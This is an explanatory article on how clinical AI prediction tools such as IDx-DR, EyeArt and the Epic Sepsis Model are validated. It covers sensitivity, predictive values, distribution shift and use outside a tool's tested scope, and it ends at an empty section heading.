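# Clinicians' trust in machine predictions when a tool's scope is misjudged

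## How clinical prediction tools are built and tested

A clinical prediction tool is software that takes a patient's data and returns a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommendation. Some tools analyze images, such as chest X-rays or photographs of the retina. Others use hospital records, for instance to warn that an inpatient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Developers test each tool for a particular question, with particular patients, equipment and settings. The cases those tests cover are the tool's validated scope. Doctors also see patients outside that scope in ordinary practice, and the software will often return an answer for them that looks like any other. Whether a doctor should act on that answer is partly a question about data and error rates. It is also a philosophical question about what justifies relying on a source she cannot check, and whether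 "trust" is the right word for relying on software. Both questions require knowing how the tools are built and what their test results measure.

### Learning from labelled cases

Engineers build most diagnostic tools by supervised learning. They collect past cases, label each one with the answer experts gave, and let a program adjust its internal numbers until its output for each case comes close to the label. The collections can be very large. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* describes a network that Google researchers trained in 2016 on more than 128,000 retinal images, each graded by ophthalmologists.

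The labels are expert opinions, and experts disagree. Hanhart and Zohar (2026) point out in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* that the "truth" against which developers measure a tool is therefore open to dispute. They add that the diagnostic tools in use do not change after regulatory clearance. A doctor who overrules one corrects only that decision, and the tool will give the same output for the next identical case.

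IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is a good example because its makers published so much about it. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to do so without a physician's reading, the first such authorisation in any field of medicine.

A member of staff photographs the patient's eyes, and one algorithm checks whether the pictures are good enough. Separate detectors then search them for the typical lesions: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Some of these detectors are neural networks, which the developers trained on over a million small patches of retinal images, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). A separately trained algorithm combines the detectors' findings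 into one result. The developers expected this design to carry less risk of ethnic bias, since a haemorrhage is a sign of the disease whatever the patient's ethnicity.

### What the clinician receives

IDx-DR is an autonomous tool, meaning it returns a conclusion that no physician has reviewed. In the trial, it could report "more than mild" retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality. "Autonomous" is a slight overstatement. Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, note that such a tool identifies people who need a specialist and leaves the final diagnosis to that specialist.

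An assistive tool gives the clinician information to consider alongside the image, and the clinician draws the conclusion. The tool may outline the retinal layers on a scan, mark a pocket of fluid or suggest a severity grade.

A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, returns prose in reply to whatever the clinician types. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the clinician adds the patient's age, diagnoses, drugs and procedures over several turns and gets advice that fits the growing description. Nobody has fixed the question, the inputs or the form of the answer in advance, so no trial could give the model a single accuracy figure, as a trial can for IDx-DR. The FDA has not cleared a statement of what such a model is for, either. By September 2026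 it had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

### The IDx-DR trial and what its numbers mean

The trial behind the authorisation ran from January to July 2017 at ten primary care practices in the United States. Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes, aged 22 or over, who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. They excluded people who reported persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who had had laser treatment or surgery on the retina. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures with one model of camera after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those without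 seeing the tool's output. The trial treated the readers' grades as correct. The tool's maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

A trial of this kind needs enough sick people to measure how many the tool finds. Partway through, recruiters began to seek out people with high blood sugar, who were more likely to have damaged retinas. The protocol allowed this practice, which is called enrichment. People recruited this way made up 319 of the 819 participants in the final analysis, and 101 of the 198 who had the disease.

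| | Disease present | Disease absent or mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Tool: not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, here 173 of 198, or 87.4 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5 percent. The commonly quoted figures, 87.2 and 90.7 percent, differ slightly because they come from a statistical model, which also corrected specificity for the enrichment.

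A doctor who has a patient's result needs to read the table the other way, from the tool's output to the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease (173 of 238, or 72.7 percent). Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not have it (556 of 581, or 95.7 percent), so about one in 23 cleared people had the disease. Both values change with how common the disease is, and enrichment had made it more common in the trial.

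The table excludes 33 participants who got no result from the tool because their photographs failed the quality check, and ten of them had the disease. The table also excludes 40 participants who lacked a complete grade from Wisconsin. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that the tool's sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent if it had been wrong about all 40.

Even that would compare well with the results of ophthalmologists who looked into the eye directly, who found 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by the same standard in three earlier studies cited in the paper. The tool also flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form.

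Many tools return a score, whereas IDx-DR returns a verdict. The usual summary of a scoring tool's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For example, if three sick patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy patients score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sick patient scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6). The AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92, compared with 0.5 expected from random guessing. Someone still has to choose the score above which the tool flags a patient. A cut-off of 0.65 flags two of the three sick patients and no healthy ones, while 0.35 flags all three sick patients and one healthy one.

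AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients. If all seven scores were halved, the AUROC would stay at 0.92, although a patient's stated risk of 80 percent would drop to 40 percent. A tool can therefore rank patients very well and still be badly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match what happens. If a tool gives 100 patients a 20 percent risk each and about 20 of them turn out to have the disease, it is well calibrated at that level; if five do, it overstates the risk fourfold.

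### Internal and external validation

The easiest test is internal validation. Developers set aside part of their data, train the tool on the rest, and measure how well it predicts outcomes in the part they set aside. External validation tests the tool on patients or institutions whose data were not used to build it.

The external test is more informative because the cases set aside resemble the training cases in ways unrelated to the disease: they come from the same cameras, the same graders and the same sort of patient. A tool that relies on some quirk of one hospital's records will still score well on more records from that hospital. An external test can also reveal poor performance in a widely used tool. Hanhart and Zohar report that the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used, reached an AUROC of only 0.63 in external validation and missed 67 percent of the patients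 with sepsis.

Tests on new data also differ in how closely they resemble a working clinic. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97 percent sensitivity on a laboratory set of images, ten percentage points above the result in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected a lower result in the trial because novices took the photographs and the tool was tested on people who came to the clinics rather than on selected images. But the reference standard was also stricter. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same flat images that the tool analyzed, whereas the Wisconsin readers had stereo images covering more than twice the area and could see swelling that the tool's images did not show. Some of the ten-point difference therefore reflects the stricter standard and some presumably reflects worse performance, but the trial's results cannot show how much each contributed.

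A sensitivity figure means little unless one knows who decided which patients were sick and by what rules. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a Dutch study of people with type 2 diabetes in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91 percent when specialists graded by a European scheme and 68 percent when they graded by an international one.

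Agarwal, Bushi and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of IDX-DR for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, pooled thirteen studies with 13,233 participants and found a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 91 percent. This is better than the 2018 trial's results, even though tools might be expected to perform worse outside the laboratory. But the uncertainty range for the pooled sensitivity is 82 to 99 percent, which includes the trial's figure, and differences in grading could account for some of the gap.

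Few prediction tools in medicine have evidence as good as that for deep-learning retinopathy tools. *Real-World Prospective Validation and Economic Evaluation of Deep Learning-based Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Ran, Ding and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of these tools that followed patients forward in real clinics. Hanhart and Zohar give the resulting AUROCs as 0.959 for disease that warrants referral and 0.974 for disease that threatens sight.

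### How common the tools are

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, by The Medical Futurist's count. The FDA cautions that the list is "not a comprehensive resource" (quoted by IntuitionLabs). Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, removed duplicates and counted devices up to early December 2025. Radiology accounted for 78 percent of them, and only three, according to the title, had been tested on patient outcomes.

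The evidence for how widely devices are used is weaker than the evidence for how many are authorised. The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it. The American Medical Association (AMA) announced in 2026, in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, that 81 percent of physicians "use AI in their practices", up from 38 percent in 2023.

The survey behind the announcement, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), supports a smaller number: 72 percent of physicians named at least one use of AI. The 81 percent figure covers "any awareness or use" and includes another 9 percent who were unsure what their practice offered. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI*, a trade report on the same survey, reported the 72 percent figure.

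Diagnosis also accounts for only a minority of that 72 percent. The most common use, at 39 percent, was summarising research and standards of care, and the next few were types of paperwork. Only 17 percent of physicians said they used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12 percent in 2024. That figure is the most relevant here, but it is based on self-reports from 1,342 physicians, and the AMA did not check what their practices had installed. It also misses some informal use. Weatherhead and colleagues cite a survey across 21 countries in which 76.2 percent of healthcare professionals had used ChatGPT, though this does not mean they had asked it about a patient.

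### A negative screen

Hanhart and Zohar describe a case in which nothing unusual has to go wrong. A resident, a doctor in specialist training, is looking at a retinal photograph of a 58-year-old who has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years and has no history of retinopathy. A primary care practice has screened the patient with IDx-DR and got a negative result. The patient is within the group for whom the tool is authorised. The photograph passed the quality check, although its quality is close to the minimum the tool accepts.

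The resident has to decide whether to accept the result. In the trial, 25 of 581 negative results were wrong, but the trial deliberately recruited people with high blood sugar, so the rate in this clinic will be different. Abràmoff and colleagues checked whether sensitivity varied with age, sex, race, ethnicity, blood sugar, the state of the lens or the trial site, and found no significant effect. That list did not include years lived with diabetes, and they did not report a separate sensitivity for photographs that only just passed. If the resident accepts the result and the tool has missed something, the patient may go untreated for a year, until the next routine screen. If she orders a full eye examination whenever she could raise doubts like these, the practice will get little benefit from the tool.

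## What a tool's scope is, and how a use can fall outside it

The resident's patient fits the FDA order for IDx-DR, which covers "adults diagnosed with diabetes who have not been previously diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy" and one camera model, the Topcon NW400. But fitting the order does not show whether the trial included people much like her patient, or whether the tool works well on such people. Whom the order covers, whom the trial included and whom the tool works well on are all questions about its scope, and the answers can differ for the same patient.

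### Intended use, validated scope and range of competence

A tool's intended use is the purpose, patients, users and conditions that its maker states and, where clearance is needed, a regulator clears. In the European Union, the text that sets out this use includes the label, instructions, sales material and the maker's clinical evaluation, according to *How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024). Under international standards, the maker should cover the medical condition, the part of the body, the patients, the users, the setting and how the product works.

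American regulators split the statement into an "intended use" and "indications for use". EyeArt, a retinopathy tool made by Eyenuk, has the same very general intended use as every device of its class, which is to evaluate images of the eye in screening for retinal disease. Its indications for use, in the FDA's (2023) clearance, are much narrower and specify the disease, the patients and three cameras. A clinician needs the narrower statement, so "intended use" here includes the indications.

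A tool's validated scope is the range of patients, inputs, settings, questions and users for which someone has tested its performance. Its range of competence is the set of cases on which it performs well, whether or not anyone has tested them. A clinician can look up the intended use and, with more work, the validated scope, but studies can only estimate the range of competence. Out-of-scope use means use on a case outside the validated scope, even if the intended use covers that case.

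The retinopathy tools show how a tool's intended use, tested range and competence can differ. The IDx-DR order has no upper age limit, but the oldest person in the trial was 84, so an 88-year-old falls within the intended use but outside the ages tested. Conversely, Eyenuk tested EyeArt version 2.2.0 with a Topcon camera when the clearance it held, for version 2.1.0, covered only two Canon models. The software could presumably read Topcon pictures before anyone had measured how well it did so. Competence can also be narrower than the tested range, because a test may show that a tool does badly, as the external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model did.

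Whether a tool performs well depends on the standard used. The makers of IDx-DR set theirs before the trial, after discussion with the FDA, at sensitivity above 85 percent and specificity above 82.5 percent. A hospital that wanted to miss no more than one case in twenty would require sensitivity of at least 95 percent, so it would consider the tool competent in a narrower range of uses.

Even the intended use is often hard to establish. Van Leeuwen and colleagues asked vendors of AI products for radiology on the European market for their intended-use statements and analyzed 139. Only seven covered all six items the study checked for. Although 116 explained how the product works, 29 described the patients and 24 the setting. Thirteen contained a disclaimer that conflicted with the product's own claims. For example, one chest X-ray tool "provides a list of suspected findings", yet its maker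 excludes using it for diagnosis or to help plan the patient's care, which seems to leave no use for the list. These figures may not describe today's market, because the statements date from 2022, most of the products held certificates under older rules, and the vendors of 46 other products did not reply.

### The dimensions of scope

A case most simply falls outside a tool's tested range when the patient belongs to a group the testers excluded. Abulibdeh and colleagues found only 34 AI devices with registered trials, and those trials almost always excluded children. Five of the twelve cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women, but doctors may still use the heart monitors from those trials in an obstetric emergency.

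The same patient can yield different input data depending on how the measurements are made. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model that learned from body mass index measured by clinic staff but is then used with figures reported by patients. Both are numbers in the same field of the record, so nothing on the screen would alert the user. Scores on the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside rating of consciousness, vary with the rater. Scanners differ in calibration, and a software update can change a scanner's images enough to affect a tool that analyzes them.

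Setting matters because hospitals and general practices see different patients. Hospital patients are usually sicker, and many have been referred by a general practitioner. A model developed on hospital admissions may therefore estimate risk inaccurately in primary care, where fewer patients have a given disease and those who do come in at an earlier stage.

A tool's output also covers only the condition the tool checks for. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the tool flagged only five of them. It flagged 13 of the 26 with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. The unflagged results were not errors, because the tool checks for diabetic retinopathy and none of these people had more than a mild form of it. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of the six unflagged people with enlarged cups had some form of glaucoma,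 though they stressed that their trial was not designed to measure this. A doctor who tells such a patient "your eyes are fine" is making a claim that the trial did not test.

A tool's use can fall out of scope over time, even if clinicians keep using it the same way. In 2016 an expert group redefined sepsis, replacing criteria based on signs of inflammation with criteria based on organ failure. A model trained on the old definition still predicts sepsis as it was previously defined. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or respiratory distress. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes how the pandemic also disrupted models that forecast hospital occupancy, because people with milder illnesses stayed away.

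The last dimension is the user's role. One brain-scan tool in van Leeuwen and colleagues' sample estimates whether a person has or will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 24 months. Its maker intends it for people at risk whom a neurologist has recommended for the scan. If a general practitioner orders it for a worried 50-year-old with no symptoms, both the user and the kind of patient have changed. The same user's role can also change. Radiologists use triage tools to move urgent scans to the top of the queue, and if the tool misses one, a radiologist still reads it in its turn. If a busy department starts to only glance at unflagged scans, the tool misses as many urgent scans as before, but more of them become missed diagnoses.

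### From the tested cases to the next one

All these cases put strain on the same inference. Let X be the data that the tool receives about a patient, and let Y be the truth about that patient, 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. The test cases come from a distribution P, meaning a population in which each combination of X and Y has a certain frequency. The new patient comes from a distribution Q. Someone who relies on the tool then reasons as follows:

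1. On cases drawn from P, the tool was right at a certain rate.
2. The new case comes from Q, and Q is like P in the respects on which that rate depends.
3. So the tool will be right at about the same rate on cases like the new one.

A trial supplies the first premise, but the second is usually an assumption. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, express the second premise's failure as an inequality between the model's predicted probability of disease for patients with data X and the true probability, Q(Y | X), in the new population. They call a model reproducible if it works on new patients from the same source population, and transportable if it works on a different but related population or on data collected by other methods. A clinician in another town usually needs transportability, but a test on new patients from the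 original hospital supports only reproducibility.

P and Q need not be identical. Sensitivity depends only on what the data of sick people look like, P(X | Y = 1). Specificity depends in the same way on P(X | Y = 0). The predictive values depend on both of these and also on P(Y), how common the disease is. A difference between P and Q, which statisticians call a distribution shift, can therefore spoil one measure and leave another intact. There are three standard types:

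- Covariate shift: P(X) ≠ Q(X), but P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). The mix of inputs changes, while patients with the same data still have the same chance of disease. An example is a model built on younger patients that meets older ones.
- Label shift, also called prior probability shift: P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), but P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). The disease becomes more or less common, while its signs in those who have it stay the same.
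- Concept shift: P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X), in the strict definition with P(X) = Q(X). The same data now go with a different chance of disease, as when experts redefine sepsis.

Under covariate shift, a model that had learned the exact risk for every possible X would stay correct. Real models only approximate those risks, and they are likely to do so poorly where they had few cases to learn from.

Label shift does not change sensitivity or specificity, but it makes the predicted risks wrong. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* notes that developers often cause it by including sick and healthy people in more equal numbers than a clinic would see. Developers who know the clinic's prevalence can correct the risks with Bayes' rule. If a model trained on equal numbers gives a patient an 80 percent risk, the odds are 4 to 1. In a clinic where 5 percent of patients have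 the disease, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19, or a risk of about 17 percent.

No such formula corrects concept shift, because the relationship the model learned no longer holds. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis (2026)* ranks it as the most severe type of shift for that reason.

A change of camera fits none of the three neatly. The disease is as common as before, but the same damaged retina produces a different picture, so P(X | Y) changes while P(Y) does not. Butler and colleagues call this an anti-causal shift because the disease causes the data. This shift matters a good deal in imaging because it can directly change sensitivity and specificity.

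Butler and colleagues also argue that pure types are the exception in healthcare, where several things tend to change at once. They describe an imaginary hospital that adopts another hospital's sepsis model and gets poor predictions. The statisticians see that the inputs are distributed differently and try importance weighting, which counts some of the old cases more heavily so that the old mix resembles the new one, but it barely helps. The hospitals use different monitors, which record the same patient differently, and the remedy is to recalibrate the measurements. As this example illustrates, statistics on the inputs can show that something has shifted without showing the cause, and the right repair depends on the cause.

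### How prevalence changes what a result means

Label shift is the easiest type to calculate. If π is the prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

negative predictive value = (specificity × (1 − π)) / (specificity × (1 − π) + (1 − sensitivity) × π)

The table applies the sensitivity (87.2 percent) and specificity (90.7 percent) from the IDx-DR trial to 1,000 people in each of three imaginary clinics.

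| Prevalence | Diseased, flagged | Diseased, missed | Not diseased, flagged | Not diseased, cleared | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 6 | 88 | 862 | 33% | 99.3% |
| 20% | 174 | 26 | 74 | 726 | 70% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 436 | 64 | 47 | 453 | 90% | 87.6% |

In the clinic with 5 percent prevalence, two out of three flagged people do not have the disease, but only about one in 136 negative results is wrong. In the clinic with 50 percent prevalence, a positive result is usually right, but one in eight people with a negative result has the disease. Both clinics use the same software, with the same accuracy as measured in the trial.

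The middle row is closest to the trial. Of the 500 participants whom recruiters did not select for high blood sugar, 97 (19.4 percent) had the disease. If the resident's clinic resembles that group, about one in 29 negative results will be wrong. But the patient's 15 years of diabetes may well raise the starting risk, which would make a negative result less reassuring.

### Why sensitivity and specificity change too

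The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes, but both can vary with the population tested. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* explains that the usual definition of sensitivity does not specify which people with the disease to count, and the share who test positive can differ between a hospital ward and a village. Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted, early writers on medical reasoning, wrongly thought that the two figures depended on the disease and not on the population.

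A test's sensitivity and specificity can vary between populations because most diseases are a matter of degree. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses the example of diabetes, with a cut-off at a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L. Every measurement has some error, so a person whose true level is 7.1 may easily test below the cut-off, while a person at 12 will not. Sensitivity therefore depends on how many of the sick people are near the cut-off, and specificity on how many of the healthy people are. In the paper's simulation, moving the whole population toward lower values made the disease rarer, lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, with swings of about 30 percent in each.

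The IDx-DR results show how severity affects sensitivity. The tool found 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and 136 of the 160 with less severe disease, or 85 percent. Sensitivity would probably be above 87.2 percent in a clinic whose patients have had diabetes for decades, and might be lower in one that screens the newly diagnosed. The first and last rows of the table are therefore rough estimates. Patients in the clinic with 50 percent prevalence are probably sicker, so the tool would probably miss fewer than 64 cases and raise more than 47 false alarms.

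Specificity also depends on what other conditions people without the disease have. Doctors use the hormone BNP to help diagnose heart failure, but kidney failure can raise it as well, so the test will give more false alarms among kidney patients.

Usher-Smith and colleagues give an example of how this can affect a decision. A family doctor wants to know whether a patient with a cold-like illness has a bacterial infection, as about 10 percent of such patients do. One study of a new test compared hospital patients who had definite infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity. With those figures, a positive result means a 78 percent chance of infection. Another study tested the general population and reported 72 percent sensitivity and 92 percent specificity, which lowers the chance to 50 percent. A doctor who uses the hospital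 study's figures will therefore overestimate the chance of infection, even with the correct prevalence.

That example is hypothetical, and the effect is not always large. A review of 23 meta-analyses, cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay* pooled studies of a laboratory test for a bowel infection and found almost no difference. Sensitivity was 99 percent and specificity 96 percent where the infection was less common, compared with 97 and 95 percent where it was more common. A clinician cannot tell from a test's overall sensitivity and specificity whether they vary with prevalence.

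### Errors, bias and off-label use

A tool can give a wrong result within its scope, so an error is not evidence of out-of-scope use. IDx-DR missed retinopathy in 25 people in the trial, all of whom were within its scope. The trial measured how often to expect such errors. A tool may be just as accurate outside its scope, but nobody knows its error rate there.

A tool can also perform poorly for one group within its scope, which is a different problem from out-of-scope use. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, separates data unlike the model's training data, where the tool ought to signal that it is uncertain, from differences between subgroups within the familiar range, where it ought to perform equally well for all. An average can hide such differences. Suppose a test includes 200 sick people, 20 of them from a minority, and the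 tool finds 164 of the 180 others but only 10 of the 20. Its overall sensitivity is 87 percent, but its sensitivity for the minority is 50 percent. The test included the minority, so the fault lies in the tool and in how its makers reported the results. The remedy is to publish results for each group, while out-of-scope use calls for a new test or a decision not to use the tool.

Off-label use means using a device in a way the regulator has not approved. This legal category overlaps only partly with out-of-scope use. Screening the 88-year-old with IDx-DR is on-label but outside the tested ages. Conversely, doctors sometimes have good evidence for an off-label use. *Malpractice in Radiology* quotes a 2007 statement in which the Society of Interventional Radiology supports such uses when they rest on "sound scientific evidence and/or sound medical opinion".

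A tool's intended use can also change without a change in the evidence. EyeArt's clearance for version 2.1.0 covered people who had never been diagnosed with "more than mild" retinopathy, while the clearance for version 2.2.0 covers only those who have never been diagnosed with any retinopathy. The update therefore excluded patients with known mild retinopathy, although the published summary does not suggest that the tool had become any worse for them.

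### Hard cases

A 17-year-old with diabetes is outside both the intended use and the validated scope of IDx-DR. So is a 20-year-old, because both the trial and the authorised wording set the minimum age at 22. The tool's ability to detect disease does not begin at that age, and there is some evidence about how it might perform in younger patients. Abràmoff and colleagues found that sensitivity did not vary significantly with age, and the lesions the tool looks for are signs of the disease at any age. Specificity, however, was higher in people over 65. They think this is because younger people often have a shiny membrane on the retina, which the software can mistake for fatty deposits. If they are right, a negative result for the 17-year-old may be nearly as reliable as an adult's, but a positive result is more likely to be a false alarm. This is a reasonable guess from a known mechanism,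 but nobody has tested it.

Paediatricians are used to such guesses. *Ethical considerations in AI for child health* points out that they often prescribe medicines off-label, because manufacturers have licensed few for children and the law restricts trials. The 17-year-old's case differs because an ordinary eye examination is available, whereas a child who needs an unlicensed drug may have no licensed alternative.

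A new camera is easier to deal with because someone can test it. Eyenuk's study compared EyeArt's results from Canon and Topcon pictures of the same people. The tool detected more than mild retinopathy in 70 of 73 affected eyes with the Canon cameras and 68 of 72 with the Topcon. The FDA then added the Topcon to the label. Before the study, a clinic that used EyeArt with a Topcon would have been out of scope. It would probably have got good results, but only by luck, since it had no way to tell this camera from one on which the tool fails. A software update inside an approved camera is harder to deal with. The use is still on-label because the camera's model name hasn't changed, but the pictures may no longer resemble the ones in the test.

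The EyeArt study is also an example of a tool whose label is broader than the group it was tested on. The label covers adults with diabetes, and the accuracy analysis for version 2.2.0 included 171 people, of whom 147 were White, 18 Black and one Asian. Eyenuk had obtained separate clearance for the earlier version, so the software had been tried on other people too. But this analysis cannot show how well the tool works for Asian patients, because it included only one.

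A dozen participants can't show much about how well a tool works for a group either. The IDx-DR trial had 12 Asian participants among the 819 in its final analysis. If they had retinopathy at the average rate, about three of them had it. A tool that found only half of all cases in Asian patients would still have a one in eight chance of finding all three. Validated scope is therefore a matter of degree, since a trial can include a group but provide little evidence about it.

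Whether a patient's ethnicity can put them outside a tool's validated scope depends on whether ethnicity affects the tool's performance. The makers of IDx-DR designed it on the theory that it would not. One could ask the same question about left-handedness, but nobody counts left-handed patients or worries about them. Deciding which differences matter requires some idea of how the tool works and how the disease shows itself. Philosophers call the general form of this difficulty the reference class problem.

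Clinicians often lack the data to judge whether a patient falls within a tool's scope. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public documents for 903 devices. They found a clinical performance study for 505, a statement that there was none for 218, and no information for the rest. Of the 505 studies, 145 gave information on sex subgroups and 117 on age subgroups. Manufacturers may have given the regulator more than is public, but a doctor usually can't learn from these documents whether a tool works in women over 80. An international consensus, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, recommends that developers state which relevant groups their data leave out.

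The definitions of scope are hardest to apply to a general-purpose language model, because they assume a fixed question and the model has none. They put every clinical use of such a model out of scope unless someone has tested that particular use, but this places a request to shorten a referral letter in the same category as a request for a premature baby's drug dose.

It is more useful to define a tool's scope by task. A hospital could fix the instructions, the type of record and the form of the answer, and then measure how often the model gets that task right. The result would apply to the model used with those instructions, so adding a follow-up question would fall outside the scope. Similarly, a high score on medical examination questions is evidence of how the model performs on tidy written cases in standard medical language. Butler and colleagues cite work showing that models trained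 on Western medical data adapt poorly to local dialects and to how people in poorer countries describe their symptoms.

Kelly mentions early evidence that users can get useful information by asking language models how certain they are, and suggests that this might one day allow a framework like his to cover such models. Dependable reports of certainty would help a clinician notice answers she should check, but she could not learn from them which questions the model had been tested on.

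## Documented uses beyond the validated scope

The accuracy a tool loses outside its tested range varies widely. The four cases here are a sepsis alarm used in hundreds of American hospitals, a score used to select patients for extra care, adult imaging software run on children's scans, and chatbots that no regulator has cleared for clinical work.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

More than half of American hospitals and health systems use electronic record software made by Epic Systems. The company's sepsis model, released in 2018, runs inside that software. Every 15 minutes it scores each adult patient from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert.

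Epic built and tested its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. A hospital reading those figures would naturally assume that the model could identify septic patients before staff did, because that is the purpose of an early warning.

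Wong, Otles and colleagues checked this at the University of Michigan's health system in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and found the AUROC of 0.63 mentioned earlier. The table shows the results for alerts at a score of 6 or higher, a cut-off within Epic's recommended range. Some of its cells are calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

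| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 percent of the septic patients while raising an alert in 18 percent of all hospital stays. About one alert in eight was correct. Only 183 of the 843 septic patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time, so a hospital would have had to handle about 38 alerts for each such patient.

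Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two sets of figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted patients as septic if their bills listed sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted.

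Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could therefore raise the patient's score, which would then reflect her suspicion. A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

Singh did not think Epic's analysis was mistaken. The company had tested how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Hospitals wanted a warning of sepsis that clinicians had not yet recognised. That use was out of scope because the prediction task was different, even though both tasks concerned sepsis.

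The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Even if Epic had defined sepsis differently, a result from three health systems might not have held at a cancer centre.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that should come before real use. It said that their low cut-off would suit a rapid response team that wants to check a wide range of patients, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

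Epic was right that each hospital has to choose a cut-off, and 183 patients is not a trivial number. But while a higher cut-off would have reduced the 6,128 false alarms, it would still have left at least 1,709 septic patients without an alert. The choice of cut-off also doesn't affect the AUROC.

Hospitals could have found most of this out before the study. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, but the researchers disagreed and criticised it as opaque. If Epic was right, customers could have read how the model defined the onset of sepsis. Any hospital with the software could also have compared the scores with its own patients' records, as Michigan eventually did.

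Daily use was less likely to reveal the problem, because nurses notice false alarms but nothing on the screen identifies the septic patients the tool has missed. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many.

### The revised model

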